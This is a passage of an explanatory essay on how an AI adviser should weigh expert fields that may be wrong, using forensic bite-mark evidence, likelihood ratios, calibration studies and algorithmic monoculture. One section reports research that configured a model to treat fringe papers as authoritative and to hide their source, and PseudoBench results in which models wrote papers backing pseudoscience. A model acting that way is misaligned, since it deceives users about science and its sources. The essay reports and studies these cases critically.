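There may be too few fields to test whether a model can recognise unreliable ones. If researchers found six discredited methods and six sound ones, a model that guessed would classify nine or more of the twelve correctly about 7 percent of the time. A model with a true accuracy of 75 percent would average nine, so the test could barely distinguish a good adviser from a lucky one. Asking for error rates instead of verdicts would help somewhat, because a numerical answer contains more information. The answer key is also provisional, since a method considered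 sound today could fail a later test.

A poor result would also be ambiguous because a model trained only on text from before 1990 would probably reason less well than a current one. Far less digital text survives from that period than from the years since. The model might accept bite-mark evidence because the literature was misleading, or because its reasoning was too weak to notice the gap in the argument. Researchers could test its reasoning by giving it simpler problems in which a conclusion doesn't follow from its premises.

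Researchers could instead ask current models about methods that nobody has properly tested yet, seal the answers, and compare them with the results of later black-box studies. Chakravorti's markets did this on a small scale in 2023, when participants traded on replications whose results were not yet public. Forecasts of this kind rule out most kinds of hindsight, but they can't be checked until someone runs the studies, which took decades to happen for bite marks.

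## How should an adviser set its confidence when a whole field may be wrong?

An adviser should estimate how likely it is that a field's methods work at all, and let that estimate limit its confidence in everything the field reports. Good average calibration across all subjects can hide large errors in one field. Even a 10 percent chance that a forensic method is no better than guessing can reduce the weight of a match by 70 percent.

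### A good average can hide a bad field

Suppose an adviser is 90 percent confident in each of 1,000 claims. Of these, 900 come from a sound field, where 95 percent of such claims are true, and 100 come from a weak field, where 45 percent are. Then 855 + 45 = 900 claims are true, so the adviser is right 90 percent of the time and looks calibrated. Yet it is 5 points underconfident in the sound field and 45 points overconfident in the weak one, so a lawyer who asks only about the weak field gets answers that are all 45 points overconfident.

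Reassuring averages are easy to find. *Alvorada-Bench* (2025), a test based on Brazilian university entrance exams, reports that models were right more than 90 percent of the time on their most confident answers. School subjects are mostly settled, so these questions resemble the 900 claims in the example above more than the 100. *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) warns that easy subjects dominate a pooled average, and gives each subject equal weight instead. Equal weighting would put accuracy in our example at 70 percent and reveal a 20-point gap.

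Researchers who measure calibration field by field find differences. In *I-CALM* (2026), GPT-4o mini was about equally well calibrated in most subjects of a hard multiple-choice exam, but notably worse in law and engineering. In *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, Gong, Li and Zhou (2026) trained models to predict from a short research proposal which of four tiers of journal had published the work. The accuracy of the best model for each field ranged from 55 percent in public administration to 85.5 percent in psychology, compared with 25 percent for guessing. The models were also more confident when they were right than when they were wrong.

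Gong and colleagues' models learned what a field accepts, which may differ from what is true. A model trained this way in 1990 might have predicted very well which journals would take papers on bite marks. A lawyer could not have learned from its good calibration whether bite marks identify people.

One remedy is multicalibration, which requires confidence to match accuracy within each of many groups of questions. *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata, 2026) uses a procedure that looks for the group and confidence level where correcting a mismatch would help most. The procedure replaces the confidence there with the accuracy observed in test data, and repeats until no large mismatch remains. In the example, it would lower the adviser's confidence on the weak field's questions from 90 percent to 45 percent.

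Even within one topic, confidence that is too high on some answers can cancel out confidence that is too low on others. Fedorova and colleagues studied a set of computer security answers from Qwen3-8B, a small open model. A predictor already calibrated by topic gave them about 76 percent confidence, and about 75 percent were right. But when the written reasoning included several plausible answers, only 50 percent were right, compared with 91 percent of the rest. Calibrating by groups based on such signs as well as by topic improved the Brier score by 4.5 to 15 percent over calibrating by topic alone.

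This offers some hope for unfamiliar fields, because an adviser's signs of hesitation may mean much the same in one subject as in another. But they probably wouldn't have helped much with bite marks in 1990, when an adviser trained on textbooks that agreed with each other would have had no reason to hesitate.

Multicalibration also needs questions with known answers from each field, as Fedorova and colleagues acknowledge, and an untested field has none. Worse, if someone had written the answer key for forensic dentistry from its textbooks, the procedure would have raised the adviser's confidence in bite-mark evidence. Any exam-based measure of calibration has this weakness, including the ones above.

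A measure that didn't depend on the answers the field already accepts would be more useful. For medicine, *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026) proposes comparing the share of positive results in each subfield's journals with the share in its trial registries, then checking whether models make more mistakes where the difference is larger. The paper leaves this as future work.

### What a match is worth if the method works

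Without test data for a field, an adviser has to reason its way to a confidence level. For a forensic match, it can start from Bayes' rule:

odds after the match = likelihood ratio × odds before the match

The likelihood ratio of a match depends on the false positive rate and on the sensitivity, which is the share of same-source pairs that examiners call a match:

likelihood ratio = sensitivity ÷ false positive rate

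PCAST's upper limit for the false positive rate in firearms comparison is 1 in 46. At that rate, if examiners never miss a true match, a reported match multiplies the odds that the suspect's gun fired the bullet by 1 ÷ (1/46) = 46. If the odds were 1 to 100 before the examiner's report, they become 46 to 100, which is a probability of 46 ÷ 146, or 32 percent.

Real examiners miss some matches. *Evidential strength of categorical expert witness statements* (Ypma, 2024) applies the same formula to published tests. In the largest study of bullets, examiners declared a match for 1,076 of 1,429 same-source pairs (75 percent) and 20 of 2,891 different-source pairs (0.7 percent), which gives a ratio of 109. This method also avoids the argument about how to count inconclusive answers, because each possible answer gets its own ratio. The table gives the ratio for an identification in each field.

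| What the examiner identifies | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|
| Type of bloodstain pattern | 6 |
| Writer, from handwriting | 17 |
| Gun, from a cartridge case | 81 |
| Gun, from a bullet | 109 |
| Shoe, from a print | 113 |
| Person, from a fingerprint | 376 |

Ypma calls these ballpark figures, but they are far below what experts and the public expect. Both groups think a fingerprint identification is stronger than a ratio of 100,000.

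A likelihood ratio of 46 means odds of 46 to 1 only if the odds were even before the match, as Cuellar (2025) points out in *The Prosecutor's Fallacy and Expert Testimony*. Assuming even odds would raise the probability from 32 percent to 98 percent. According to PCAST, some statisticians would start from even odds for a single suspect, but from odds of 100,000 to 1 against for someone found by searching a database of 100,000 samples. In the second case, the same match gives a probability of about 0.05 percent.

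### Adding doubt about the method

All of this assumes that the method works. Let v be the probability that it does, and suppose that otherwise examiners declare a match half the time, whatever the truth. Then examiners will declare a match with probability

- v + 0.5(1 − v) if the samples share a source
- v/46 + 0.5(1 − v) if they don't

and the likelihood ratio is the first divided by the second:

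likelihood ratio = (v + 0.5(1 − v)) ÷ (v/46 + 0.5(1 − v))

| v | Likelihood ratio of a match | Probability, starting from odds of 1 to 100 | Highest possible ratio, if a working method never made a false match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46 | 32% | No limit |
| 0.99 | 38 | 27% | 199 |
| 0.9 | 14 | 12% | 19 |
| 0.5 | 2.9 | 3% | 3 |
| 0 | 1 | 1% | 1 |

The ratio falls so quickly because a method that doesn't work produces 23 times as many false matches as one that does. At v = 0.9, the overall false positive rate is about 7 percent. Roughly 2 percentage points come from ordinary mistakes and 5 from the chance that the method is worthless.

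Averaging the ratios instead would give the wrong answer (0.9 × 46 + 0.1 × 1 = 41.5), because a worthless method accounts for far more than its share of the matches against innocent people.

The last column shows why doubt about a field caps the weight of any single finding. More careful work can remove only the 2 points of ordinary mistakes, and removing them all would bring the ratio to (1 + v) ÷ (1 − v), which is 19 at v = 0.9. Suppose an adviser has 10 percent doubt about a method but accepts that, if it works, it errs only once in 11 million cases, as the FBI's former fingerprint chief claimed. That low error rate would raise the ratio for a match only from 14 to 19.

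A surprising match should also lower v, the probability that the method works. A working method will seldom match an unlikely suspect, but a worthless one will do so half the time. If v starts at 0.9 and the odds on the suspect are 1 to 100, a single match lowers v to 0.36. An adviser that hears of many matches against implausible suspects should therefore begin to doubt the method as well as the suspects' innocence.

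The assumption that examiners using a worthless method declare a match half the time is only a convenience. The ratio at v = 0.9 would be 31 if they declared one 10 percent of the time, and 9 if they declared one 90 percent of the time, perhaps because detectives had told them whom to expect. A failed method can also be worse than guessing, as it was for the 53 fire investigators in the burnt rooms.

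### Why more examiners and papers add so little

Suppose a second examiner confirms the match. If the method works and the two examiners make mistakes independently, the second can catch the first's slips, and the ratio rises from 46 to 46 × 46, or 2,116. But if the method doesn't work and both learned the same faulty rule, the second will agree with the first. At v = 0.9, the second opinion therefore raises the ratio only from 14 to just under 19, and no number of further examiners can raise it past 19.

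A paper should raise an adviser's confidence that a method works only if the paper would be less likely to exist, or to report what it does, if the method didn't work. Raymond Rawson's study of bites in wax hardly raises confidence in bite-mark identification. His team measured how much teeth vary. They would have found the same variation whether skin records teeth faithfully or distorts them badly, so the study has a likelihood ratio of 1 as evidence about skin.

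Perhaps that is too strict, since a field with a sound method might be a little more likely to publish favourable papers. Suppose such a paper has a 95 percent chance of appearing if the method works and a 90 percent chance if it doesn't. Ten of them, if independent, would raise v from 0.5 to 0.63 and the ratio of a match from 2.9 to 4.1, and a hundred would raise v above 0.99.

That last figure shows how an adviser could reach unwarranted certainty by counting papers. The hundred papers are not independent if they share an untested premise. Once ten authors have assumed that skin records the shape of teeth accurately, ninety more will probably assume it too, whether or not it is true, so their papers add almost no evidence for it.

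Repeating experiments doesn't correct a design flaw they share. Another 10,000 answers from the closed-set firearms studies that PCAST criticised would make their estimate of the error rate more precise but no less misleading.

### What one good test can do

A black-box study is different because its result depends directly on whether the method works. Suppose examiners judge just ten pairs from different sources and make no false match. A method with a false positive rate of 1 in 46 would manage this 80 percent of the time, and coin-flipping would manage it once in 1,024 attempts. The likelihood ratio is about 820, enough to raise v from 0.5 to 0.999. (The study must include same-source pairs too. Otherwise an examiner who never declared a match would get a perfect score.)

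Ten pairs are enough to rule out coin-flipping, but not a poor method. A method with a false positive rate of 10 percent would make no errors on ten pairs about a third of the time, so researchers need a larger study to rule it out.

If the true error rate is p, the chance of no errors in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect score is the one that makes this chance 5 percent, which works out at

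p ≈ 3 ÷ n

*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends this "rule of three" to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication, provided n is above 30. After a hundred comparisons without a false match, the false match rate could therefore still be as high as 3 percent. For ten comparisons, the rule gives 30 percent and PCAST's exact calculation gives 26 percent. To support a claim of one error in 11 million, examiners would need to complete about 33 million comparisons without a mistake.

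The rule is easy to misuse by counting the wrong trials. In an FBI firearms study that PCAST reviewed, examiners compared items from different guns 704 times and made no false matches, which suggests an upper limit of about 0.4 percent on the error rate. But they reached a definite conclusion in only 18 of those comparisons. If only those 18 are counted, the error rate could be as high as 15 percent.

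Trials also have to be independent, because a hundred comparisons by one person mostly measure that person's skill. *Accuracy, Repeatability, and Reproducibility of Firearm Comparisons Part 1* (2021) accounts for differences between examiners and estimates an average false positive rate for bullets of 0.66 percent, with a plausible range of 0.3 to 1.4 percent. It cautions that an individual examiner's error rate may fall outside this range.

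The first example used an upper limit for the error rate. With PCAST's best estimate for firearms, 1 in 66, the match would have left a probability of about 40 percent instead of 32. Using the upper limit is sensible when the main worry is convicting an innocent person, but an adviser that used upper limits for everything would be underconfident about most sound methods. It should tell the user which figure it used.

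### Which field counts as the field?

Before anyone has run a good test, an adviser has to estimate v from how similar methods turned out. The trouble is deciding which methods are similar. This is the comparison class problem, and for bite marks it could move v almost anywhere:

- **Methods in PCAST's 2016 table.** Two of the seven, fingerprints and simple DNA samples, met its standard. That suggests a v of about 0.3, although a method can fall short of the standard and still work.
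- **Comparison methods that researchers later tested at scale.** Examiners did better than chance in all five of the fields that Ypma covers, including shoeprints, for which PCAST had found no suitable studies. That suggests a v close to 1, but fields with a good method may be more willing to take the test.
- **Forensic dentistry.** Its practitioners identify human remains well from dental records, which is an easier task.

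Knowing which discipline a claim comes from doesn't help an adviser much in setting its confidence. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* reports the highest replication rate for education, but that rate is based on only 13 papers. The Center for Open Science found no field in the social and behavioural sciences that did consistently better than the others across SCORE's three kinds of check.

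A narrower class fits the case better but has less data behind it. Ypma gives an extreme example, in which examiners make all their mistakes on the hardest 1 percent of different-source pairs. For those pairs, the ratio would be 100 times lower than the average, so a fingerprint match would have a ratio of about 4 instead of 376. A smudged print from a crime scene may well be one of the hard ones. Estimates can also differ when they come from the same data. Ausdemore, Hendricks and Neumann (2018), in *Review of several false positive error rate estimates for latent fingerprint examination*, discuss a Miami police study for which published false positive rates range from about 3 percent to as high as 1 in 18 (about 5.6 percent).

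Cuellar describes a related difficulty in a murder case, with the details changed. Police found a zip pull in the defendant's garden that was consistent with the victim's jacket. A shop had ordered five million zips of that kind, but nobody knew how many zips of other kinds were in the state. The likelihood ratio would be 101 if there were 500 million of them, but only 11 if there were 50 million.

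In this example the guess cancels out if we use the same population throughout. A larger population raises the likelihood ratio but lowers the starting odds by the same factor, so the odds that this pull came from the victim's jacket are about 1 in 5 million either way. Mixing populations can give the wrong odds, for example if the likelihood ratio is based on all the zips in the state and the starting odds on a handful of suspects.

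Software engineers who calibrate a model by groups must also choose the groups. *MCGrad* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) reports that practitioners often struggle to specify them, which is one reason the researchers built their method. Meta now uses it in hundreds of models. An algorithm can find groups in which recorded outcomes differ from predictions, but it can't find a weak field whose errors nobody has recorded.

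A reasonable compromise is to start from a broad class and then adjust for what the particular method requires. If an adviser in 1990 had given each of the three premises of bite mark comparison (about teeth, skin and examiners) an 80 percent chance, assuming the others held, v would have been 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.51. The adviser could then raise or lower v based on the warning signs in the literature. This is still guesswork, but the adviser can show each step to a user who disagrees.

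### When nobody has tested the method

Untested methods are common in court. Judicature's *How Trial Judges Should Think About Forensic Science Evidence* lists widely held false beliefs, including the belief that there are enough test data to estimate the accuracy of most forensic methods American courts have admitted.

PCAST says that without suitable estimates of accuracy, an examiner's statement that two samples are similar has "no probative value", which means a likelihood ratio of 1. The calculation above gives a match a ratio of nearly 3 at v = 0.5. Both views are defensible, because a match by an untested method may well be informative, but a court can't know how informative without a measured error rate. The difference matters little in practice, since both ratios are far too low to convict someone.

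An adviser doesn't need a precise v for a method it seriously doubts. The ratio is 1.8 at v = 0.3 and 5.1 at v = 0.7, so people who disagree this much about the method should still agree that a match is weak evidence. The estimate matters far more when v is high, since moving from 0.9 to 0.99 nearly triples the ratio. An adviser should therefore put most of its effort into estimating v for methods it is inclined to trust.

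The adviser then has to explain the result. Standard phrases are a poor way to do this because they mean different things to different people. Cuellar cites a European scale on which a ratio of 50 is "moderate" support and 500 is "moderately strong". Ypma notes that scientists in other fields call a ratio of 1,000 "decisive", while forensic scientists call it moderately strong.

A single precise number has its own risk. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) cautions that users may trust such a number too much even when a model is well calibrated on average, and that its stated confidence may be learned rhetoric. A range with a reason attached is probably safer. For an untested method, an adviser could tell the defence lawyer something like this:

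> Nobody has measured how often this method matches the wrong person. A match is perhaps two to five times as likely when the samples come from the same source as when they come from different sources. That range is a judgement about the method, and a proper test could change it a lot.

The adviser should leave the starting odds to the user, who knows the rest of the case. If the starting odds were 1 to 100, a match of this strength leaves the probability at 5 percent or less. If other evidence had already made the odds even, the match raises the probability to between 65 and 84 percent, but the other evidence contributed far more to that result than the match did.

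## What goes wrong when an adviser distrusts experts too easily?

An adviser that distrusts experts too easily rejects good evidence along with bad. A prisoner may stay locked up because the adviser dismissed an exonerating DNA test, or a patient may go without a drug that works. Most expert claims are better supported than bite-mark analysis, so the case for trusting experts is stronger than a list of such scandals suggests.

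### The case for letting experts decide

In *Epistemic Dependence*, the philosopher John Hardwig (1985) considers beliefs that most people hold without having seen the evidence, such as the belief that smoking causes lung cancer. A layperson hasn't done the research, couldn't do it without years of training, can't judge whether others did it well, and might not understand it. Hardwig argues that her belief is still rational if she has good reason to think that someone else has good reasons for it. Otherwise, people would become less rational as their society's knowledge grew.

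Hardwig goes further and argues that she usually ought to defer. If she insisted on thinking everything through for herself, her beliefs would be "relatively uninformed, unreliable, crude, untested". She can raise objections, but only people with the expert's training can tell whether they are good ones. Experts depend on each other in the same way. Hardwig describes a particle physics paper with 99 authors and says many contributors to such a paper won't know how a given number in it was reached.

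A simple calculation supports this. Suppose an expert answers 90 percent of yes-or-no questions correctly, a layperson answers 70 percent correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will disagree on 34 percent of the questions, and the expert will be right on about 79 percent of those. The layperson will be right 90 percent of the time if she always follows the expert, 80 percent if she tosses a coin whenever they disagree, and 70 percent if she always follows her own view. Disagreement should lower her confidence in the expert's answer from 90 percent to about 79 percent, but she should still accept it.

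Hardwig allows a layperson to refuse to defer to an expert who has a stake in the answer, is lying, or is covering for colleagues. He also grants that the best experts of the day can be wrong.

His argument has two further conditions that are easy to miss. The experts' research must be of a kind that can settle the question, and the chain of people trusting other people must end with someone who has the evidence. Bite mark comparison failed on both counts. Hardwig published his paper in the year that an Alabama jury convicted Charles McCrory, and nothing in it justifies the jury's trust in the dentist, though the jurors would have struggled to discover that. (Goldman's criteria are partly an attempt to help people in their position.)

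Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, defends a milder rule for people who consult AI systems. They should treat a reliable system's answer as a strong reason, without discarding their own reasons. They should hold back from deferring if the question lies outside the area where someone has validated the system, if the system makes systematic errors, if a comparable authority disagrees, or if they have evidence the system probably didn't consider. The same rule would work for an AI adviser that consults experts. The adviser would have held back on bite marks, because no one had validated the method, and would have trusted most of medicine.

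### An AI that has read everything and tested nothing

Like Hardwig's layperson, an AI adviser hasn't run the tests, but it can follow most of the mathematics, so it has less reason than the layperson to defer to experts about whether a conclusion follows from published data.

When the answer depends on things that nobody wrote down, an AI adviser has about as much reason as a layperson to defer to experts. Hardwig quotes an example of an amateur who gains access to an observatory and finds a result that contradicts astronomy. The amateur could rightly assume that he had made a mistake. An AI adviser that concludes by its own reasoning that a whole field is wrong should first consider whether it has made a mistake too.

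Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* that the deeper knowledge of what doesn't work is found in failed experiments, rejected grant applications and laboratory talk, and that little of it reaches a model's training data. I think the unpublished failures might be a reason to trust a field less, but insiders may also have good unpublished reasons for their views.

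### Turning a model towards fringe physics

Someone can also deliberately make a model reject a sound consensus. In *Large language models eroding science understanding*, Collins, Grote and colleagues (2026) set up two custom versions of ChatGPT, both running GPT-5.1. They gave one version ten papers on the fine structure constant, a number that sets the strength of the electromagnetic force and that no accepted theory predicts. The other got ten papers on gravitational waves. All the papers came from viXra, a website for work outside the scientific mainstream.

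Without retraining the models, the researchers told them to treat the papers as authoritative, not to compare the papers with mainstream physics, and not to give references that led back to viXra. Choosing the papers took about ten hours per topic.

Experts then scored the answers to 11 questions for correctness, giving each a mark out of ten. The ordinary model scored between 6 and 10 on every question, and the altered versions scored between 0 and 2. One question was whether the fine structure constant can be expressed by the Madelung constant, a number from the theory of crystals. The ordinary model's answer was that there was no known relationship, while the altered model's answer was yes, with a description of an "exact" formula. Team members who weren't physicists could not have told which answer was correct without help.

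Collins and colleagues conclude that reading so widely may make a language model's judgment worse, because scientists learn whom to trust mostly by talking to each other face to face, and the model has no access to those conversations.

The experiment is good evidence that a model is easy to misconfigure, but it is a weak test of the larger claim. The instructions forbade the comparison that any judgment would have required, and a physicist who followed them would have written similar answers. Giving the model the same ten papers without the instructions would have helped. The ordinary GPT-5.1 gave answers that favored mainstream physics, despite having had no contact with physicists. Collins and colleagues attribute this to the mainstream's dominance of technical writing on the internet. If they are right, deference to the literature worked in this case.

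*PseudoBench* (2026) gives some idea of how much the instructions matter. It asked seven AI research systems to write papers in support of pseudoscience, such as a perpetual motion machine. Codex, an OpenAI system running GPT-5.4, abandoned or reversed the claim in 7 percent of its papers. With a neutral prompt, it did so in 48.5 percent, which is still a poor result. Rejecting a perpetual motion machine doesn't require informal knowledge from laboratories, so the fault is more likely to be compliance than a lack of contact with scientists.

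An older experiment provides better evidence for the face-to-face claim. Collins, Reyes-Galindo and Ginsparg (2017), in *A note concerning primary source knowledge*, examined the software that screens submissions to the main physics preprint server. It caught 88 percent of the physics papers that human moderators went on to reject, but it passed a 1996 paper by Joseph Weber. Weber was a pioneer of gravitational wave detection, but most specialists had stopped believing his claimed detections around 1975. Collins asked around in the field and couldn't find anyone who had read the paper, though nothing in its text showed that specialists were ignoring it.

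But the software compared only vocabulary and style, whereas a language model can read the books in which Collins describes Weber's fall from favour. Models can also learn some of what experts think from recorded judgments. Bao and colleagues collected scientists' ratings of research hypotheses and trained a small model on them. In 69 percent of biology comparisons, it picked the hypothesis that an expert considered more novel. On the different task of judging which of two papers was better, conference reviewers agreed with each other only 61 percent of the time. Three models without this training did badly, and their ratings never correlated with the experts' above 0.35.

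Contact with practitioners can also mislead. Forensic dentists trained each other, sat on the same board and met at the same conferences. Someone who had spent years in their company would have learned whom the field trusted and come away believing in bite-mark analysis. Collins, Reyes-Galindo and Ginsparg say that they are discussing credibility among scientists, not truth.

### Suspicion without judgment

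Telling a model to be more critical tends to make it doubt sound claims as well as flawed ones. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) reports an experiment that tested three such prompts on six models. The most detailed prompt listed the exact statistical checks to perform. Some models then trusted impossible statistics less, but every model that did so also trusted valid statistics less. The chatbots that described Joachim Boldt's unretracted papers as retracted made a similar mistake.

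In *Beyond Belief*, Kanaan, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured the downside of suspicion in models that can act. They gave five models false and genuine notices about payments, passwords and schedules. A short warning about misinformation cut the share of false notices that Gemini-3.6-Flash acted on from 29 to 7 percent, but it also cut the share of genuine requests the model carried out from 89 to 48 percent.

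The model became more selective with the warning and was about seven times as likely to act on a genuine notice as on a false one, up from three times. But the warning prevented 22 harmful actions per 100 false notices and 41 useful ones per 100 genuine notices. If one notice in ten is false, the warning is worthwhile only if a harmful action does at least 17 times as much harm as a useful one does good. Gemma-2-27B lost far fewer useful actions, which fell from 99 to 92 percent, while harmful ones fell from 72 to 52 percent. These were everyday notices, not expert claims, so the figures may not carry over to scientific questions.

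In forensic science, the cost can fall on an innocent person. Suppose a man is in prison because a dentist matched his teeth to a bite on a murder victim. A laboratory later tests saliva from the wound and finds another man's DNA. Assume that

- the other evidence makes the odds of his guilt even
- the bite mark match is three times as probable if he is guilty
- the laboratory would wrongly exclude the real biter once in 1,000 tests, for example by swapping samples
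- the biter was the killer

The odds of guilt are then 1 × 3 × 1/1,000, or a probability of 0.3 percent. An adviser that has read about the forensic scandals and discounts every method equally would give the DNA result no more weight than the bite mark. Its odds would be 1 × 3 × 1/3, or a probability of 50 percent, because discounting the methods equally discards most of the DNA evidence for innocence.

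An adviser who rejects DNA testing along with the weak forensic methods would lose much of the evidence against those methods, because DNA testing exposed the FBI's wrong hair matches.

### South Africa and the AIDS drugs

In 1999, President Thabo Mbeki of South Africa told members of parliament that a large scientific literature described the HIV drug AZT as dangerous. Collins, Reyes-Galindo and Ginsparg recount that he urged them to read it for themselves on the internet. This is a very good example of the thinking for oneself that Hardwig discusses. *A socio-political history of South Africa's National Health Insurance* traces Mbeki's interest to a newspaper article by a magistrate with no medical training.

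Some of the papers he had in mind were by scientists who had once led their fields, but specialists no longer took them seriously. More than 5,000 scientists and clinicians signed a declaration that HIV causes AIDS. According to *"Make America Healthy Again" will make the world sicker*, a 2025 opinion article, Mbeki's government dismissed the declaration and described the drugs as a conspiracy by pharmaceutical companies. This appealed to Hardwig's exception for biased experts. The exception is legitimate, but anyone can invoke it against almost any expert, because most are paid by somebody.

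*The adequacy of policy responses to the treatment needs of South Africans* cites an estimate that the delay caused more than 330,000 deaths and led to 35,000 babies being born with HIV. Researchers reached this estimate by comparing the number of people who received the drugs between 2000 and 2005 with the number the country could reasonably have treated. *Conspiracy beliefs and knowledge about HIV origins among adolescents in Soweto* cites another estimate, that starting in 1998 instead of 2001 would have prevented 171,000 infections. Collins, Reyes-Galindo and Ginsparg mention only 10,000 avoidable deaths, without a calculation. All these figures depend on a guess about what a different government would have done, but even 10,000 avoidable deaths would be a disaster.

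Collins and his co-authors think that only people immersed in the field could have known which papers to ignore. I doubt it in this case. In a 1994 trial in the United States and France, AZT had reduced HIV transmission from mother to baby by about two thirds. A reader who asked which side had tested its claim could have found that trial, but would have found nothing by asking the same about bite marks.

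### Why famous failures mislead

People notice and remember discredited methods more than sound ones. Journalists write about wrongful convictions, for example, but rarely about blood alcohol tests that gave the right answer. An adviser that estimates how often experts are wrong from the cases it has read about will therefore guess too high.

Selective coverage can make experts seem far less reliable than they are. Suppose 1,000 fields each have one central belief that their experts hold, and 50 of these beliefs are false. Writers cover 60 percent of the false beliefs as scandals and 2 percent of the true ones as stories of experts who turned out to be right. An adviser would then read about 30 failures and 19 successes, and might conclude that experts are wrong 61 percent of the time, when the true figure is 5 percent.

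PCAST's list of methods is also a selective sample. It covers comparison methods, which the National Research Council had already criticised, and leaves out routine chemical tests. The low pass rate on that list is therefore weak evidence about the reliability of forensic science as a whole, and even weaker evidence about cardiology.

Journals have the opposite bias, towards successes, and some failures are missing from every list because nobody has discovered them yet. An adviser can't assume these biases cancel out. It could get a fairer estimate by listing accepted claims from an old textbook before checking what became of them, then counting how many held up.

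### When is each mistake worse?

How much doubt is too much depends on what happens next. Let F be the cost of acting on a claim that is false, and M the cost of failing to act on one that is true. Acting is the better choice when the probability of the claim is above

F ÷ (F + M)

The ratios of harm below are only illustrations. The first follows the legal maxim that it is better for ten guilty people to go free than for one innocent person to suffer.

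| Decision | Cost of wrongly acting | Cost of wrongly holding back | F : M | Act above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convict a defendant | An innocent person goes to prison | A guilty person goes free | 10 : 1 | 91% |
| Give antibiotics for suspected meningitis | An unnecessary course of drugs | Death or brain damage | 1 : 50 | 2% |
| Offer HIV drugs to infected pregnant women | Wasted money and side effects | Babies born with HIV | 1 : 10 | 9% |

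The high threshold for a criminal conviction justifies a lot of suspicion towards the prosecution's experts, but not as much towards evidence for the defence. If a defendant is 95 percent likely to be guilty, a test result that is only ten times as probable if he is innocent as if he is guilty lowers that to 66 percent, far too low to convict. A court can therefore reasonably require more of a method when it is used to incriminate a defendant than when it is used to clear one.

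A patient with suspected meningitis should take the antibiotics even if she thinks the doctor is probably wrong. Before a risky operation for a mild complaint, however, she should want strong evidence and a second opinion. An adviser that always trusted doctors to the same degree would serve her badly in one of these cases.

Policy decisions affect far more people, so either mistake can be enormous, but a government can often start a programme in a few hospitals, measure the results, and then expand or stop it. Waiting for certainty also carries a risk if people are dying in the meantime. Given the ratio in the table, Mbeki should have provided the drugs even if he thought there was an even chance that the experts were wrong. Refusing would have been justified only if he was more than 91 percent sure they were wrong. Medical experts' authority is limited here, because they know whether a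 drug works but have no special knowledge of how much a country should spend on it.

The consequences of being wrong should affect what people do, but not the adviser's estimate of whether the experts are right. If a defence lawyer and a health minister ask about the same laboratory test, the adviser should give both the same error rate, even if the lawyer has good reason to challenge the test and the minister to buy it.

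## What changes when many people rely on the same few models?

When many people rely on the same few models, the average number of mistakes may stay the same, but more people make the same mistakes at the same time. A model can give the same wrong answer about a method to everyone who asks, and a second model will often give that answer too. However, if somebody notices the error, a developer can correct a shared model once for all its users.

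### The same average, a different spread

Suppose experts assess 1,000 cases, and each assessment has a 5 percent chance of being wrong. If the errors are independent, the number of errors will average 50, with a standard deviation of √(1,000 × 0.05 × 0.95), or about 7, and will almost always fall between 30 and 70.

Now suppose that all 1,000 assessments depend on one judgment, such as whether skin accurately records the shape of teeth, and that this judgment has a 5 percent chance of being wrong. The average is still 50 errors, but there is a 95 percent chance of no errors and a 5 percent chance of 1,000.

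Most real situations lie in between. If ρ is the correlation between the errors in any two cases, then

standard deviation of the total = 6.9 × √(1 + 999ρ)

| Correlation between errors (ρ) | Average errors | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 7 |
| 0.01 | 50 | 23 |
| 0.1 | 50 | 69 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 154 |
| 1 | 50 | 218 |

A correlation of 0.01 would be invisible to someone comparing a few cases, yet it more than triples the spread.

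Bite mark comparison was closer to the bottom of this table than the top, because every comparison relied on the same untested premises. But certified dentists still often disagreed about the same injury, and in *People v. Milone* they did so in front of the judge, which was at least a warning. The failures also mostly stayed within their fields: false rules about burn patterns, for example, did not make hair comparison worse.

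A shared AI adviser removes much of that variety. A prosecutor, a defence lawyer and a judge who might have consulted three different people could all ask the same model. A general fault, such as trusting certifying boards too much, would affect its answers about bite marks, bullet lead and heart drugs at once. The result still falls short of "none or all thousand", because a model's answers vary with the wording of the question and by chance. *ClinEdge* (2026), a test of seven AI systems on difficult patient cases, reports that the same system sometimes answered the same case differently on different dates.

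### Algorithmic monoculture

Researchers call widespread reliance on the same few models algorithmic monoculture, by analogy with planting a single crop that one disease could wipe out. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) is an early formal treatment. In its model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool of candidates, and each can rank the candidates with its own method or with a more accurate shared one. Under some conditions, each firm does better with the shared method whatever the other does, yet when both use it, they hire weaker candidates on average than if both had used their own methods.

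Second opinions can become less useful when everyone relies on the same model. Suppose nine doctors are each right 80 percent of the time and their errors are independent. A majority of them will be right 98 percent of the time. If a model is right 90 percent of the time, each doctor has a good reason to adopt it. But once all nine follow the model, their majority is right only 90 percent of the time, because they all give the same answer.

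*Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani et al., 2022) examined different systems that share components. Sharing training data reliably made the systems' outcomes more alike. Results were mixed when systems shared a foundation model, a large general model that developers adapt to particular tasks. The first finding matters more for people who consult several AI advisers, because different companies train their models on much of the same public text.

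### Do different models make different mistakes?

Models' errors are less independent than their different makers would suggest. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with the 33 percent expected from random choice. In a second set of 349 models, the figures were 42 and 13 percent. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when different companies had built them.

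The comparison with random choice exaggerates the problem somewhat. Examiners make some wrong options tempting, and people choose those too. If the answer key is wrong, models that all answer correctly will also appear to share an error. This would affect the most accurate models most, because they make few real errors.

Newer models show the same tendency on a different task. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 pick the better of two replies. Each was right 91 to 93 percent of the time, but they were wrong together 7.7 times as often as independent errors would predict. The average correlation between their errors was 0.56. A standard formula converts this into an effective number of independent judges:

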